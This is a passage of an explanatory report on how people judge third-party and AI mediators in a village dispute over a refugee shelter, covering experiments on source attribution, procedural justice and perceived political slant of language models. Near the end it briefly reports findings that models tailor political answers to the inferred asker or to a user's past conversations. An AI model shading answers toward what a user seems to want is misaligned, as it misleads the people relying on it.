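Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested the idea during an ongoing conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. Both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan less favourably when they believed the other side had written it.

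The opponent can also be someone in one's own camp. Maoz and colleagues found that Jewish hawks, like Arab participants, saw a proposal from Israel's dovish government as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. In Engelen, the opponents' hardliners might reject an idea because it came from their own moderates.

A mediator can get around some of this by presenting a proposal as its own. *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation* (Pruitt and Johnson, 1970) reports an experiment with 96 students in which negotiators made substantial concessions when a mediator suggested a settlement halfway between their positions. The mediator's involvement also eased the feeling of weakness that comes with conceding. Carnevale and Choi give the example of Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general, who asked China to release captured American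 pilots. China could make this concession to him much more easily than to the American president.

If supporters in Engelen thought of an earlier curfew for the shelter, opponents might therefore take the idea more seriously from a mediator than from the supporters themselves. But opponents who later learned where the idea came from might feel tricked and trust the mediator's next proposal less.

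### The accent study

An experiment on accents suggests that a messenger's manner matters even when people already know which side the messenger is on. Grant, Shahwan and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of accent on the evaluation of trust-building efforts during conflict*, played a recorded proposal in Hebrew to 449 Jewish Israelis. The proposal called for renewed security cooperation, Palestinian action against violence and an end to Israeli measures such as punitive house demolitions. All participants were told that the speaker was a Palestinian delegate. They were randomly assigned to hear him speak with a heavy Arabic accent, a mild one or no detectable accent.

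On a seven-point scale of how good the proposal was for Israel, listeners gave it an average of 3.52 when the speaker had no accent, 3.42 when the accent was mild and 3.12 when it was heavy. Only the difference between no accent and a heavy accent was statistically reliable, and accent explained about 1% of the variation in ratings. Listeners' politics affected how much they liked the proposal but did not change the effect of the accent.

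Listeners rated the heavily accented delegate as less competent and less warm, and these impressions statistically accounted for the lower rating of his proposal. They also saw him as a more typical Palestinian, but this did not explain their harsher view of him. His trustworthiness ratings did not differ reliably between the accents. So it seems a messenger can lose support by coming across as less competent and warm, even when people don't find him less honest.

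Grant and colleagues collected their data in May and June 2023, before the Hamas attack of 7 October and the war that followed. They did not test the effect of a mediator's accent, but they suggest it for future research.

### Procedural justice: accepting a result one dislikes

So far, a fair third party looks likely to disappoint both sides. Research on procedural justice is more encouraging, because people also care about how a third party reaches a decision. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, who reviewed this research in a 1988 book, argue that people see the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing in the group. People especially want four things: voice, meaning a chance to give their side; respect; neutrality, meaning consistent rules and decisions based on facts; and trust in the authority's motives.

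People seem to find a procedure fairer when they can speak, even if what they say can't change the decision. Lind and two colleagues had an experimenter set work goals for students. Some students could comment before the decision, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Those who commented too late to affect the goal thought the procedure was fairer than those who couldn't comment did, but less fair than those who commented beforehand did.

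In interviews with Chicago residents about the police and courts, Tyler found that people who felt fairly treated were more willing to accept decisions, including ones that went against them. Lind and others studied litigants in US federal courts who could reject an arbitrator's award and go to trial, and found that those who thought the hearing was fair were more likely to accept the award. The freedom to refuse makes this study closer to mediation than most court research. But it didn't randomly assign litigants to fair and unfair hearings, and people who like an award may remember the hearing as fairer. People who are generally trusting also rate an identical procedure as fairer.

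Mediation users tend to be more satisfied than people who go to trial and to see their outcomes as fairer, according to *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*. But few studies assign cases to mediation or trial at random, so the people who choose mediation, or who settle, may be easier to satisfy.

Outcomes also affect how people judge procedures. In an experiment reported in *Influence of Movement Toward Agreement and Third Party Intervention* (Conlon and Ross, 1992), the outcome a third party imposed influenced almost every measure of fairness. In another experiment by Conlon and Ross, participants reacted best when they won on most of the issues or got the midpoint, and worst when they won only on the issue they cared about most. They also thought third parties who justified their actions were fairer than those who apologized or made excuses.

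A further limit applies to polarized disputes. In 2000, US federal agents seized Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy, from his relatives in Miami to return him to his father. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed Americans before and after the raid. People with strong moral convictions about where the boy belonged judged the decision mainly by whether it matched those convictions. Their earlier views on whether the authorities' procedures were fair made little difference. Villagers who see the shelter as a question of basic decency, or of their daughters' safety, may react the same way.

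### A third party that belongs to neither group

An outsider is probably neither camp's first choice. Suppose the villagers of Engelen rate their trust in possible mediators from 0 to 10, and will begin mediation only with one they rate 4 or higher. A refugee charity gets 8 from supporters and 2 from opponents, while an outsider gets 5 from each. Both average 5, but only the outsider is rated high enough by both camps for mediation to begin.

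The outsider would lack the goodwill people feel toward a friend, so they should react worse to an unwelcome proposal from it than to the same proposal from a friend. But they should be less likely to look for a trick in a welcome proposal from the outsider than in one from an enemy's friend. The outsider should also be well placed to pass on ideas that people would reject from an opponent, judging by the 80% who approved of the arms plan when it was attributed to policy analysts.

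However, an outsider may seem ignorant. In Arnold's experiment in *Mediator Insight* (2000), disputants found a mediator more credible when they believed the mediator knew a lot about their interests and needs, and this credibility made the mediator more acceptable. Conlon, Carnevale and Ross (1994) found in *The Influence of 3rd-Party Power and Suggestions on Negotiation* that third parties also became more acceptable when they suggested settlements with the highest possible value for both sides. It would help an outsider in Engelen to find out early whether the number of residents or the curfew matters more to opponents.

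Trust in an outsider may also take time to lead to cooperation. In a repeated game run by Oestman and Wilson, groups that had been in conflict chose whether to trust each other. Unbiased monitors encouraged cooperation over time, while biased ones hindered trust. A mediator that writes one draft and leaves would get little of this benefit.

The prediction from procedural justice is mixed. In-Mind's *Fairness Judgments* explains that people care more about what a procedure implies for themselves than for others. This could help a mediator, because each camp can tell directly whether the mediator listened to it but can only guess whether the whole process was balanced. But if people value respect because it confirms their standing in a group, respect from an outsider may count for less.

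Disputants may also decide that a supposed outsider has ties to one side. In these experiments, the researchers usually told participants what ties the third party had, but in real disputes people often have to guess, perhaps from the text in front of them. After watching the same Beirut coverage, the pro-Arab students concluded that the editors were personally somewhat pro-Israeli, and the pro-Israeli students concluded that they were somewhat anti-Israeli. If the camps in Engelen read a mediator's draft this way, each could treat the outsider as the other side's friend.

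## Experiments that present the same words as coming from an AI or a person

People who read an AI mediator's draft will usually know that an AI wrote it, and may judge it partly on that basis. To find out how much this matters, researchers give everyone the same text, tell some people it came from an AI and others it came from a person, and compare the ratings. The results conflict, partly because researchers ask different questions and compare the AI with very different people.

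### How the experiments work

Suppose a researcher prints 200 copies of a compromise for Engelen, half naming an AI system as the author and half naming a human mediator, and hands them out to villagers at random. The villagers rate the copies attributed to the AI 4.5 for fairness on average, and those attributed to the mediator 5. Because the words are identical, the difference must come from either the label or chance.

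If an experiment compared a text written by an AI with one written by a person, readers might react to differences in style as well as to the AI or human label. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* that AI-written news tends to be more logical and to rely less on stories than journalists' work does.

Label experiments measure how the label changes people's reactions to the same words, so they can't show whether an AI writes fairer drafts than a human. They work only on people who believe the label. The researcher also has to choose which person to compare the AI with, and the AI may look much better next to a campaigner for the other side than next to a neutral professional.

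### The AI penalty

In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (*Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, 2025) surveyed 1,850 people chosen to represent German adults about online political discussions. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarizing contributions, checking facts or flagging disruptive behaviour. The researchers randomly attributed three tasks to AI and three to humans. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the process to be, for instance whether it would be fair and whether people like them would be heard.

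When humans did the task, 47.4% of people were willing to take part, compared with 40.0% when an AI did it. The share who expected good quality fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an AI penalty, meaning that people rate a task or text lower because they are told AI did it. By these figures, an AI mediator could lose roughly one in six willing participants before mediation starts.

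The penalty was smaller among people who thought AI would benefit society and among those who readily saw human qualities in it, such as a sense of humour. It was larger among people who worried about AI's risks. Those who used AI more often were slightly less put off from taking part, but their expectations of quality were no higher. General attitudes to technology made no difference. Of the 761 people who had no interest in at least one of the discussions, 45% cited distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

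This pattern could make it harder to win acceptance from both sides, because worries about AI may be more common on one side than the other. If they were more common among opponents of the shelter in Engelen, an AI mediator would lose more opponents at the start, and the people who turned up would lean towards supporting the shelter. However, the German study asked only about imaginary discussions. Nobody used an AI or had to meet an opponent, and some people who say they would stay away might come if the issue affected their own street.

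*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a project with Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker as collaborators, used a setting closer to a real quarrel. Participants read heated conversations invented by a language model, such as one about whether companies or consumers are responsible for protecting the environment. A facilitator then stepped in with a message. The wording was the same whether the facilitator was labeled "AI" or "human", but participants rated the facilitator lower on both warmth and competence when the label was "AI". The project's explanation is that people doubt an AI's social judgment in emotionally charged settings.

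Participants who had already been exposed to the AI facilitator were much less averse to it than other participants. Some of the penalty may therefore come from unfamiliarity and fade with use. The write-up gives no sample size or effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much of the penalty would remain. The participants were also onlookers who had no personal stake in how well the facilitator handled the quarrel.

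A similar penalty appears when people want to be understood. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people found the same advice less empathic and less reliable when they thought it came from an AI, though just as easy to understand. The differences were small, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people rated an AI's replies as more supportive than human ones, but felt more heard when they believed a human had replied. With accurate labels, AI and human replies scored about the same. An AI mediator could therefore respond well and still leave people feeling less heard, which matters because people care so much about having a voice.

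### Hearing the other side's arguments from an AI

People seem to respond better to a message they disagree with when it comes from an AI rather than a person. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,116 participants read a message arguing against their own view on a divisive issue. In the first two, the message was about universal healthcare and was attributed to either ChatGPT or a human.

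| Experiment | Stated source | Biased | Trying to persuade | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ChatGPT | 4.14 | 5.17 | 6.16 |
| First | Another participant | 4.64 | 5.59 | 5.30 |
| Second | ChatGPT | 4.21 | 5.26 | 6.35 |
| Second | An expert on the topic | 5.06 | 6.54 | 5.82 |

Readers thought the human expert was more biased than ChatGPT and much more intent on persuading them.

The other two experiments looked at how this impression affected people's responses. Readers were more open to a message about vaccination, and more willing to share it, when they thought it came from an AI model rather than a social media influencer. Readers of a message about gun control felt somewhat warmer towards the other side when the message was attributed to an AI rather than an advocacy group. Their average rating of the other side on a "feeling thermometer" was 40.5 with the AI as the source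 and 36.0 with the group.

Walsh (2025) reports in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that Tormala thinks people stop listening to an opponent because they assume the opponent is uninformed, biased and only trying to win, but don't assume this about an AI. Tormala also warned that the research did not depend on whether the messages were accurate, so people's openness to AI messages could also help misinformation spread.

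The choice of human sources favours the AI here, because influencers and advocacy groups have obvious reasons to persuade people, while a human mediator is supposed to have none. The findings suggest that opponents of the shelter in Engelen might listen to the case for it more willingly from an AI than from a refugee charity. A human outsider might do just as well, much as the arms plan won nearly as much approval when it was attributed to unnamed policy analysts as when it was attributed to President Reagan.

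### The machine heuristic

Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the assumption that something is objective and free of ideology because a machine produced it. If people make this assumption, an AI label should weaken the hostile media effect, the tendency of each side to see a balanced text as biased against it.

*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,197 Americans. Everyone read the same article on gun regulation, which gave three arguments for regulation and three against. The byline named a journalist, an AI called JAMIE, or both. When it named only JAMIE, readers rated the article as less biased, by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.4 points in the second. The joint byline had no reliable overall effect, perhaps because readers thought the journalist could still choose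 which facts to use.

The AI byline worked on people with negative or moderate views of AI but made no difference to enthusiasts, the group the researchers had expected it to influence most. One suggested explanation is that sceptics were pleasantly surprised to find an AI writing such a professional article. If so, the effect may have faded, because the data come from September and November 2022 and few people would now be surprised.

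The questions also asked about the author, for instance whether the author opposed gun regulation. Some readers may have answered "no" because they think a program has no opinions, even though they found the article slanted. This distinction matters for a mediator because a villager could believe the AI has nothing against her and still think its draft treats her camp unfairly.

People don't always trust an AI when they believe it is unbiased. In the experiment reported in *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), people thought AI journalists were less biased than human journalists but trusted the AI journalists less.

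The shortcut may also affect one side more than the other. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 participants. Reading a fact-check helped people tell true claims from false ones even when they knew that an AI was involved. In some cases, knowing this also made Republicans see less political bias in the fact-check. Such an effect could help an AI mediator if it reassured the side that distrusts the usual human mediators without putting off the other side.

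### Impartiality and self-interest

Even people who think an AI is more impartial may not want one. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where a human manager decided and one where an AI did. On a scale from –10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is), the average answer was 4.2. Yet 76.7% preferred the human. They thought a human would give them a better chance of getting the job, and one complained that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm".

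In a second experiment, 369 people chose between an AI that the researchers described as impartial and a human they described as biased. The decisions involved hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans.

| Direction of the human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the participant's favour | 63% | 37% |
| Against the participant | 19% | 81% |
| Unknown | 37% | 63% |

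A third experiment found a weaker shift toward AI. Among people who imagined that others in their industry looked down on them, 41.4% chose an AI interviewer, compared with 19.3% of those who imagined that others respected them. Most people chose the human interviewer even when they had reason to fear prejudice.

These were choices about who should make a decision, whereas a mediator cannot impose one. The same reasoning could still apply in Engelen. Each camp might like a mediator who favors its side, but the other camp would refuse. If the remaining human candidates all seem likely to favor one side, and nobody is sure which, an AI could become the option that both camps accept. In the experiment, though, the researchers told people that the AI was impartial, while the villagers would have to be convinced of it.

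### A null result on policy messages

Labelling a message as AI-generated sometimes makes no detectable difference to how persuasive it is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told some people that an "expert AI model" had generated it and others that a policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

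The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The labels also did not reliably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. People had not simply ignored the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it. Older people, however, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

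The experiment was large enough to rule out a big penalty for the AI label but not a small one. Its margin of error allows for the possibility that the label reduced persuasion by up to 2.9 points, almost a third of the messages' average effect. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies that people rarely discuss and don't feel strongly about, so that the messages would have room to persuade. Readers who have no side in an issue have little reason to care which side the author is on. The result is therefore better evidence about ordinary policy information than about a dispute like the one in Engelen.

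### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between these experiments arises because they measured different outcomes. People tend to rate AI well on bias and intent to persuade, but poorly on warmth and on whether they feel heard. Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their opinions, which does not necessarily depend on either kind of rating. A mediator needs to seem both unbiased and attentive, so people may not accept an AI mediator just because it seems unbiased.

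The timing of the question also matters. Zoizner and colleagues asked 2,011 Americans to choose between pairs of social media posts before reading the stories behind them. Some posts came from "AI News", a made-up outlet described as working without any human intervention. If the source didn't matter, participants would choose each type of outlet in about half of its comparisons.

| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
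|---|---|---|
| Partisan outlet on the reader's side | 64% | 58% |
| AI News | 41% | 45% |
| Partisan outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |

People trusted the AI outlet about as little as they trusted their opponents' outlet. This was true for abortion and immigration as well as for less divisive topics, and even among people who generally trusted AI. People also trusted CBS News, the researchers' neutral human source, more than AI News. By contrast, the people who rated the gun-regulation article had no choice about reading it. So an AI may seem fairly neutral to people who have read its work but still fail to attract readers. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the same gap in emotional support.

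Most of the evidence that AI seems less biased comes from people who read a single text, and the result may also change when people are involved themselves. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory defend it in a live debate. A chatbot wrote every reply from the same instructions, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a human, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker.

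People were less persuaded when they thought they were debating an AI, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points, compared with about 13 when they thought they were debating a human. They also rated the supposed AI as less neutral, by half a standard deviation, and as a greater threat to their freedom to think what they liked. The difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the difference in persuasion. But people rated neutrality after the debate, so changing their minds may have led them to rate their opponent as more neutral.

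Another weakness of the comparison is that Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their supposedly human opponent was human, which may have left more trusting people in the human-label group. The excluded people did not differ reliably in age, education or initial belief, and the result held when the researchers adjusted for a difference in gender.

An earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues used the same kind of debate on conspiracy theories in general and found no meaningful difference between the AI and human labels. To explain the difference in results, Ballot and colleagues suggest that health matters more to people personally, and that people have grown warier of chatbots. Both explanations would count against an AI mediator in Engelen, where the dispute is personal and the villagers have had years to form opinions about AI. But the chatbot was arguing against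 the participants, which a mediator would not do. That may have made it seem somewhat less neutral, though the supposed humans made the same kind of case.

The choice of humans to compare the AI with also helps explain these findings. Lu and colleagues compared it with people who seemed to have taken a side. Ballot and colleagues compared it with a student, a journalist and a trainee social worker, none of whom had an obvious stake, and the German survey compared it with human moderators. The AI did worse than the humans in the latter two studies. It may be a good replacement for a partisan messenger but a poor one for a human whom both camps already regard as neutral. Such a human may be hard to find in Engelen, where both camps complained about the municipality.

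### Disclosure and explanation

Evidence from live group discussions suggests that disclosing that a mediator is an AI loses it little support once people are taking part. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) put people into chat groups of four or five to discuss whether to use AI in healthcare. A program called ArgumentBot compared each conversation with a list of arguments drawn from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, it picked an argument that nobody had mentioned and asked whether the group had considered it.

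In the second of two experiments, with 2,611 participants, the bot appeared under four names: "Alex", "Alex (Moderator)", "Alex (AI Participant)" and "Alex (AI Moderator)". Only the last two identified it as an AI. Groups without the bot raised 15.4 different arguments on average, compared with 17.4 for groups with "Alex (Moderator)" and 16.6 for groups with "Alex (AI Moderator)". The difference between the two moderators was not statistically reliable.

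Disclosing that the moderator was an AI may still have weakened its authority. The bot drew out more arguments as a moderator than as an ordinary participant when it had no AI label, but its title made no reliable difference when it was labeled. People may defer more to a human moderator than to an AI one, although Vuk and colleagues did not test this directly.

Participants felt that the discussion was less representative of different views when the AI moderator took part, and this drop was almost the same size whether or not they knew it was an AI. They also felt that people had less balanced opportunities to contribute. Adding missing arguments may have seemed fair to the researchers, but it probably felt like an interruption to some participants. In this experiment, the moderator's behavior mattered more than whether it was labeled an AI. However, the topic was not very divisive, and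 the participants had not chosen the moderator.

A developer can also disclose how much of the work the AI does. Zoizner and colleagues cite research by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi in which people found news less credible when an AI had produced the whole article than when it had only helped make the text clearer. If a mediator only tidies up a human's draft, the developer should therefore say so. But adding a human does not always help. In the medical study, people rated advice from a human and an AI together no better than advice from an AI alone, and in the gun-regulation study, crediting both a human and an AI removed most of the AI's advantage on perceived bias.

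Explaining more about how a system works does not always increase trust. In a 2016 experiment, René Kizilcec studied students in an online course who graded one another's work before an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless the grade came with an explanation of how the adjustment worked. When Kizilcec also showed them the detailed figures behind their grade, their trust fell again. The amount of explanation made little difference for students who got the grade they expected.

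The more recent experiments described here mostly vary whether people know that an AI is involved, not how well they understand it. Kizilcec's result suggests that a mediator's explanation would matter most to the side that dislikes the draft. A short account of how the system weighed the villagers' statements might persuade people on that side that they had not been singled out, but a long one would give them more to object to, especially if it warned that the model is known to lean one way.

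An explanation can also reveal a rule that one camp thinks is unfair. If the larger camp in Engelen learned that the system gives both camps equal space, it might reject a draft it would otherwise have accepted.

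## Surveys and experiments on which side a model is thought to favour

People who learn that an AI wrote a draft may also think it favours one side. Some base this on answers they have read, and others on what they have heard about the company that made it. The question has become partisan in the United States, where President Trump has attacked "woke" AI and signed an executive order calling for "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and some Democrats fear that the order will tilt AI to the right. People would have the same suspicions about an AI mediator as they have about the language model it runs on.

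### Rating answers without knowing which model wrote them

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied how slanted AI models' answers look to readers. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). They then showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*). The readers made 180,126 judgments, or about 18 each.

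Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that readers said which answer in a pair was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then which way the bias went. The researchers averaged these judgments into a score for each model, with negative numbers for a lean towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored –0.17. Readers thought it leaned left on 27 of the 30 topics and neither way on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored –0.02. Readers saw no lean on 21 topics, a lean towards the Democrats on six and towards the Republicans on three.

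An average of this kind can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose 100 villagers in Engelen judge two drafts. A judgment counts as –1 if the villager thinks the draft favours the shelter's supporters, +1 for the opponents, and 0 for neither.

| | Favours supporters | Favours neither | Favours opponents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 17 | 83 | 0 | –0.17 |
| Second draft | 50 | 17 | 33 | –0.17 |

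Both drafts get the same score, but 83 villagers think the first one is fair and only 17 think so of the second.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also found that Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. Republicans thought the slant was stronger. On 18 of the 30 questions, readers from both parties thought nearly all the models leaned left.

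Many Democrats here saw a slant in their own favour, whereas Vallone and colleagues found that each side thought the same Beirut news coverage favoured the other. When even the favoured side notices a slant, the text probably has one. Democrats may also have been more candid because they were comparing anonymous answers in a survey and had nothing to lose by admitting that one favoured them.

The ratings did not closely match the companies' reputations. Readers rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning, with a perceived slant four times as strong as that of Google's, which they rated the least slanted. They rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning, although the company's owner, Elon Musk, has campaigned against left-wing bias in AI. The average ratings for Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were too close to neutral to show a reliable lean.

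A model made by the Chinese company Alibaba gave one of the answers that readers thought leaned left. The answer supported abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable, and it mentioned neither victims' families nor the possibility that executions deter crime. Such an answer can be slanted by what it omits even if every claim in it is defensible. A mediator's summary of the debate in Engelen would have the same problem if it left out the noise readings.

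The researchers repeated the exercise with the major models available by late summer 2025, and Hall describes the results in *AI's Political Architecture*. Readers rated every model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and this time they put xAI's Grok furthest to the left. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did, but even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models Hall compares by party.

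Readers also rated the quality of the answers. Republicans rated Republican-leaning answers higher than Democrats did, and the reverse was true of Democratic-leaning answers. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers that seemed to have no slant.

That is encouraging for a mediator, but it conflicts with some of the earlier evidence. The pro-Israeli participants in Arad and Carnevale's study based their trust on whether a proposal suited them, and most people in Claudy and colleagues' experiment preferred a human who was biased in their favour. Balance is easier to like when you have nothing at stake. The survey readers were judging a general answer about, say, the death penalty, while the people in the two earlier studies had a stake or imagined having one. Some readers may also have called an answer slanted because they thought it was badly argued,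 rather than the other way round.

### Changing the wording

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to take a neutral stance. Their answers then used words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides" more often. Readers saw less slant in these answers, thought they were of higher quality and were more willing to use the model that wrote them. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, who had seen the most at first. This would be an easy improvement to make to an AI mediator, since anyone setting one up can add a sentence to its instructions.

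But Hall told Harrison that neutral wording can favour the status quo, and that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh the wish to look unbiased. A chatbot asked about the death penalty can describe both positions and stop there. A mediator that did the same in the shelter dispute might offend nobody, but it might also settle nothing, because a compromise has to specify how many people will live in the shelter and when they must be home.

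Softer words may also be too small a change. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) reports two experiments in which an OpenAI model edited opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. Conservatives had rated these headlines as especially untrustworthy. In the first experiment, the model could only swap emotional words for milder ones. For instance, it changed an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act to a "criticism", and a "license to discriminate" to a "permission to discriminate".

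The 176 Republicans in that experiment found the edited headlines no more trustworthy or complete than the originals, and were no more open to considering the writer's view. A separate group of 100 conservatives, who saw the two versions side by side, did notice a small difference. They rated the anti-conservative bias of the milder, edited headlines at 59.4 out of 100, compared with 63.1 for the originals.

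In the second experiment, the model could restructure the sentence. It changed a claim that Trump's order was a license to discriminate into a report that people viewed the order as permitting discrimination, and it separated the order's stated purpose, simpler hiring rules, from its alleged effect. Conservatives found these headlines more trustworthy and complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against the change, although Feroz and Kunst had thought they might see it as watered down.

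This result is encouraging for systems that reword one side's messages for the other, but the experiment was an easier test than a real dispute. The model's instructions told it to move towards "a conservative communication style", so it adapted the text to one audience rather than aiming for a midpoint. Feroz and Kunst didn't test conservative headlines rewritten for liberals. The liberals were also reading somebody else's opinion. If a supporter of the Engelen shelter writes that the protests are racist and the system changes this to "some residents view the protests as racist", she may feel that it has removed her point.

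Feroz and Kunst also had AI models simulate the readers. The simulated conservatives responded to the word swaps that had no effect on real conservatives, and three of the six models predicted an angry reaction that real liberals did not have. Testing a mediator's wording only on simulated readers could therefore mislead a developer.

### Later tests and changed rankings

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the same 30 questions to newer models, asking for answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, DeepSeek gave only left-leaning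 arguments in 70% of its answers, Anthropic's Claude in 43%, Grok in 40% and Gemini in 7%. Gemini gave both sides in the rest of its answers.

Google's model was still the least slanted, as in both rounds of survey ratings in 2025. OpenAI's was again the most left-leaning, as in the first round, and DeepSeek's, which readers had rated nearly neutral in that round, was second. Grok, which readers had rated furthest left the summer before, now gave right-leaning answers more often than any other model, though still less often than left-leaning ones. Some of these changes may be due to the different method, because the Post counted arguments while the earlier studies asked readers for their impressions. OpenAI said it could not replicate the Post's findings, and Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how people use Claude.

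A detailed critique, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, suggests that the Post's instructions produced much of the slant. Its author repeated the test, got similar figures, and then removed the instructions step by step. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As the Post published it | 80.0% | 43.3% |
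| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the style instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions were those where one answer had little support even in the party the test assigned it to, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Answering no to this does not favour the Democrats over the Republicans. The style instructions were unrelated to politics. One was not to give "the essay" a title, and the author suspects the word "essay" alone nudged the models towards arguing for one side, though the evidence is weak.

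The effect of length matters for mediators because people often want short texts from them, such as a one-paragraph summary of an evening's argument or a compromise in three sentences. The models in this test dropped one side's arguments most often under that kind of limit. However, a mediator that has just read the villagers' own statements has both sides' arguments in front of it, unlike a chatbot answering a general question.

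An answer can include both sides' arguments and still favour one. When AI models graded the answers more finely, they found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's, even in the most favourable version of the test. Most of these answers seriously considered the right's arguments but slightly favoured the left, as a draft settlement might.

Forcing a model to choose gives another ranking. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used its interface for developers, which does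 not show what people see in ChatGPT. That objection would matter little for a mediator, because developers would probably build one through the same interface. But mediation would not call for a forced choice between two candidates.

The type of test matters for smaller models too. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports the results of two political quizzes given to seven chatbots in 2025. Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, landed at the far right of both quizzes, but in the Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok had moved to the right on one quiz but came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's platform Truth Social, scored as liberal on both quizzes despite its ownership and the handful of conservative outlets it cited.

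A model's owner can also change it quickly. Brookings recounts that in July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix. The version he released the next day named low birth rates. If 's-Hertogenbosch had chosen a model in spring because tests showed it was balanced, neither camp could have been sure it was still balanced by the council debate in September.

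Models may also adapt their answers to the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that the usual questionnaires partly measure how models accommodate the person they infer is asking. If so, some of the left-wing lean in such tests is a response to the tester, and people with other views would get different answers.

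ChatGPT's answers about the 2026 midterms leaned slightly more towards the user's own party when it could draw on past conversations. In the last days before the vote, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 users in five states ask the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI models rated each answer on a seven-point scale from favouring Democrats to favouring Republicans, without being shown which setting had produced it. The shift was a tenth of a standard deviation. ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote, and its sources and tone hardly changed. The difference seemed to come from which points the answers emphasized.

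A tenth of a standard deviation is too little for most people to notice, but its direction matters in a mediation. If villagers on each side asked their own chatbot to explain the same draft, both sides could get a version that leaned slightly their way and come to the meeting a little further apart. A mediator that both sides use together, with no memory of either side, would avoid this.

### Telling people that ChatGPT is biased against their party

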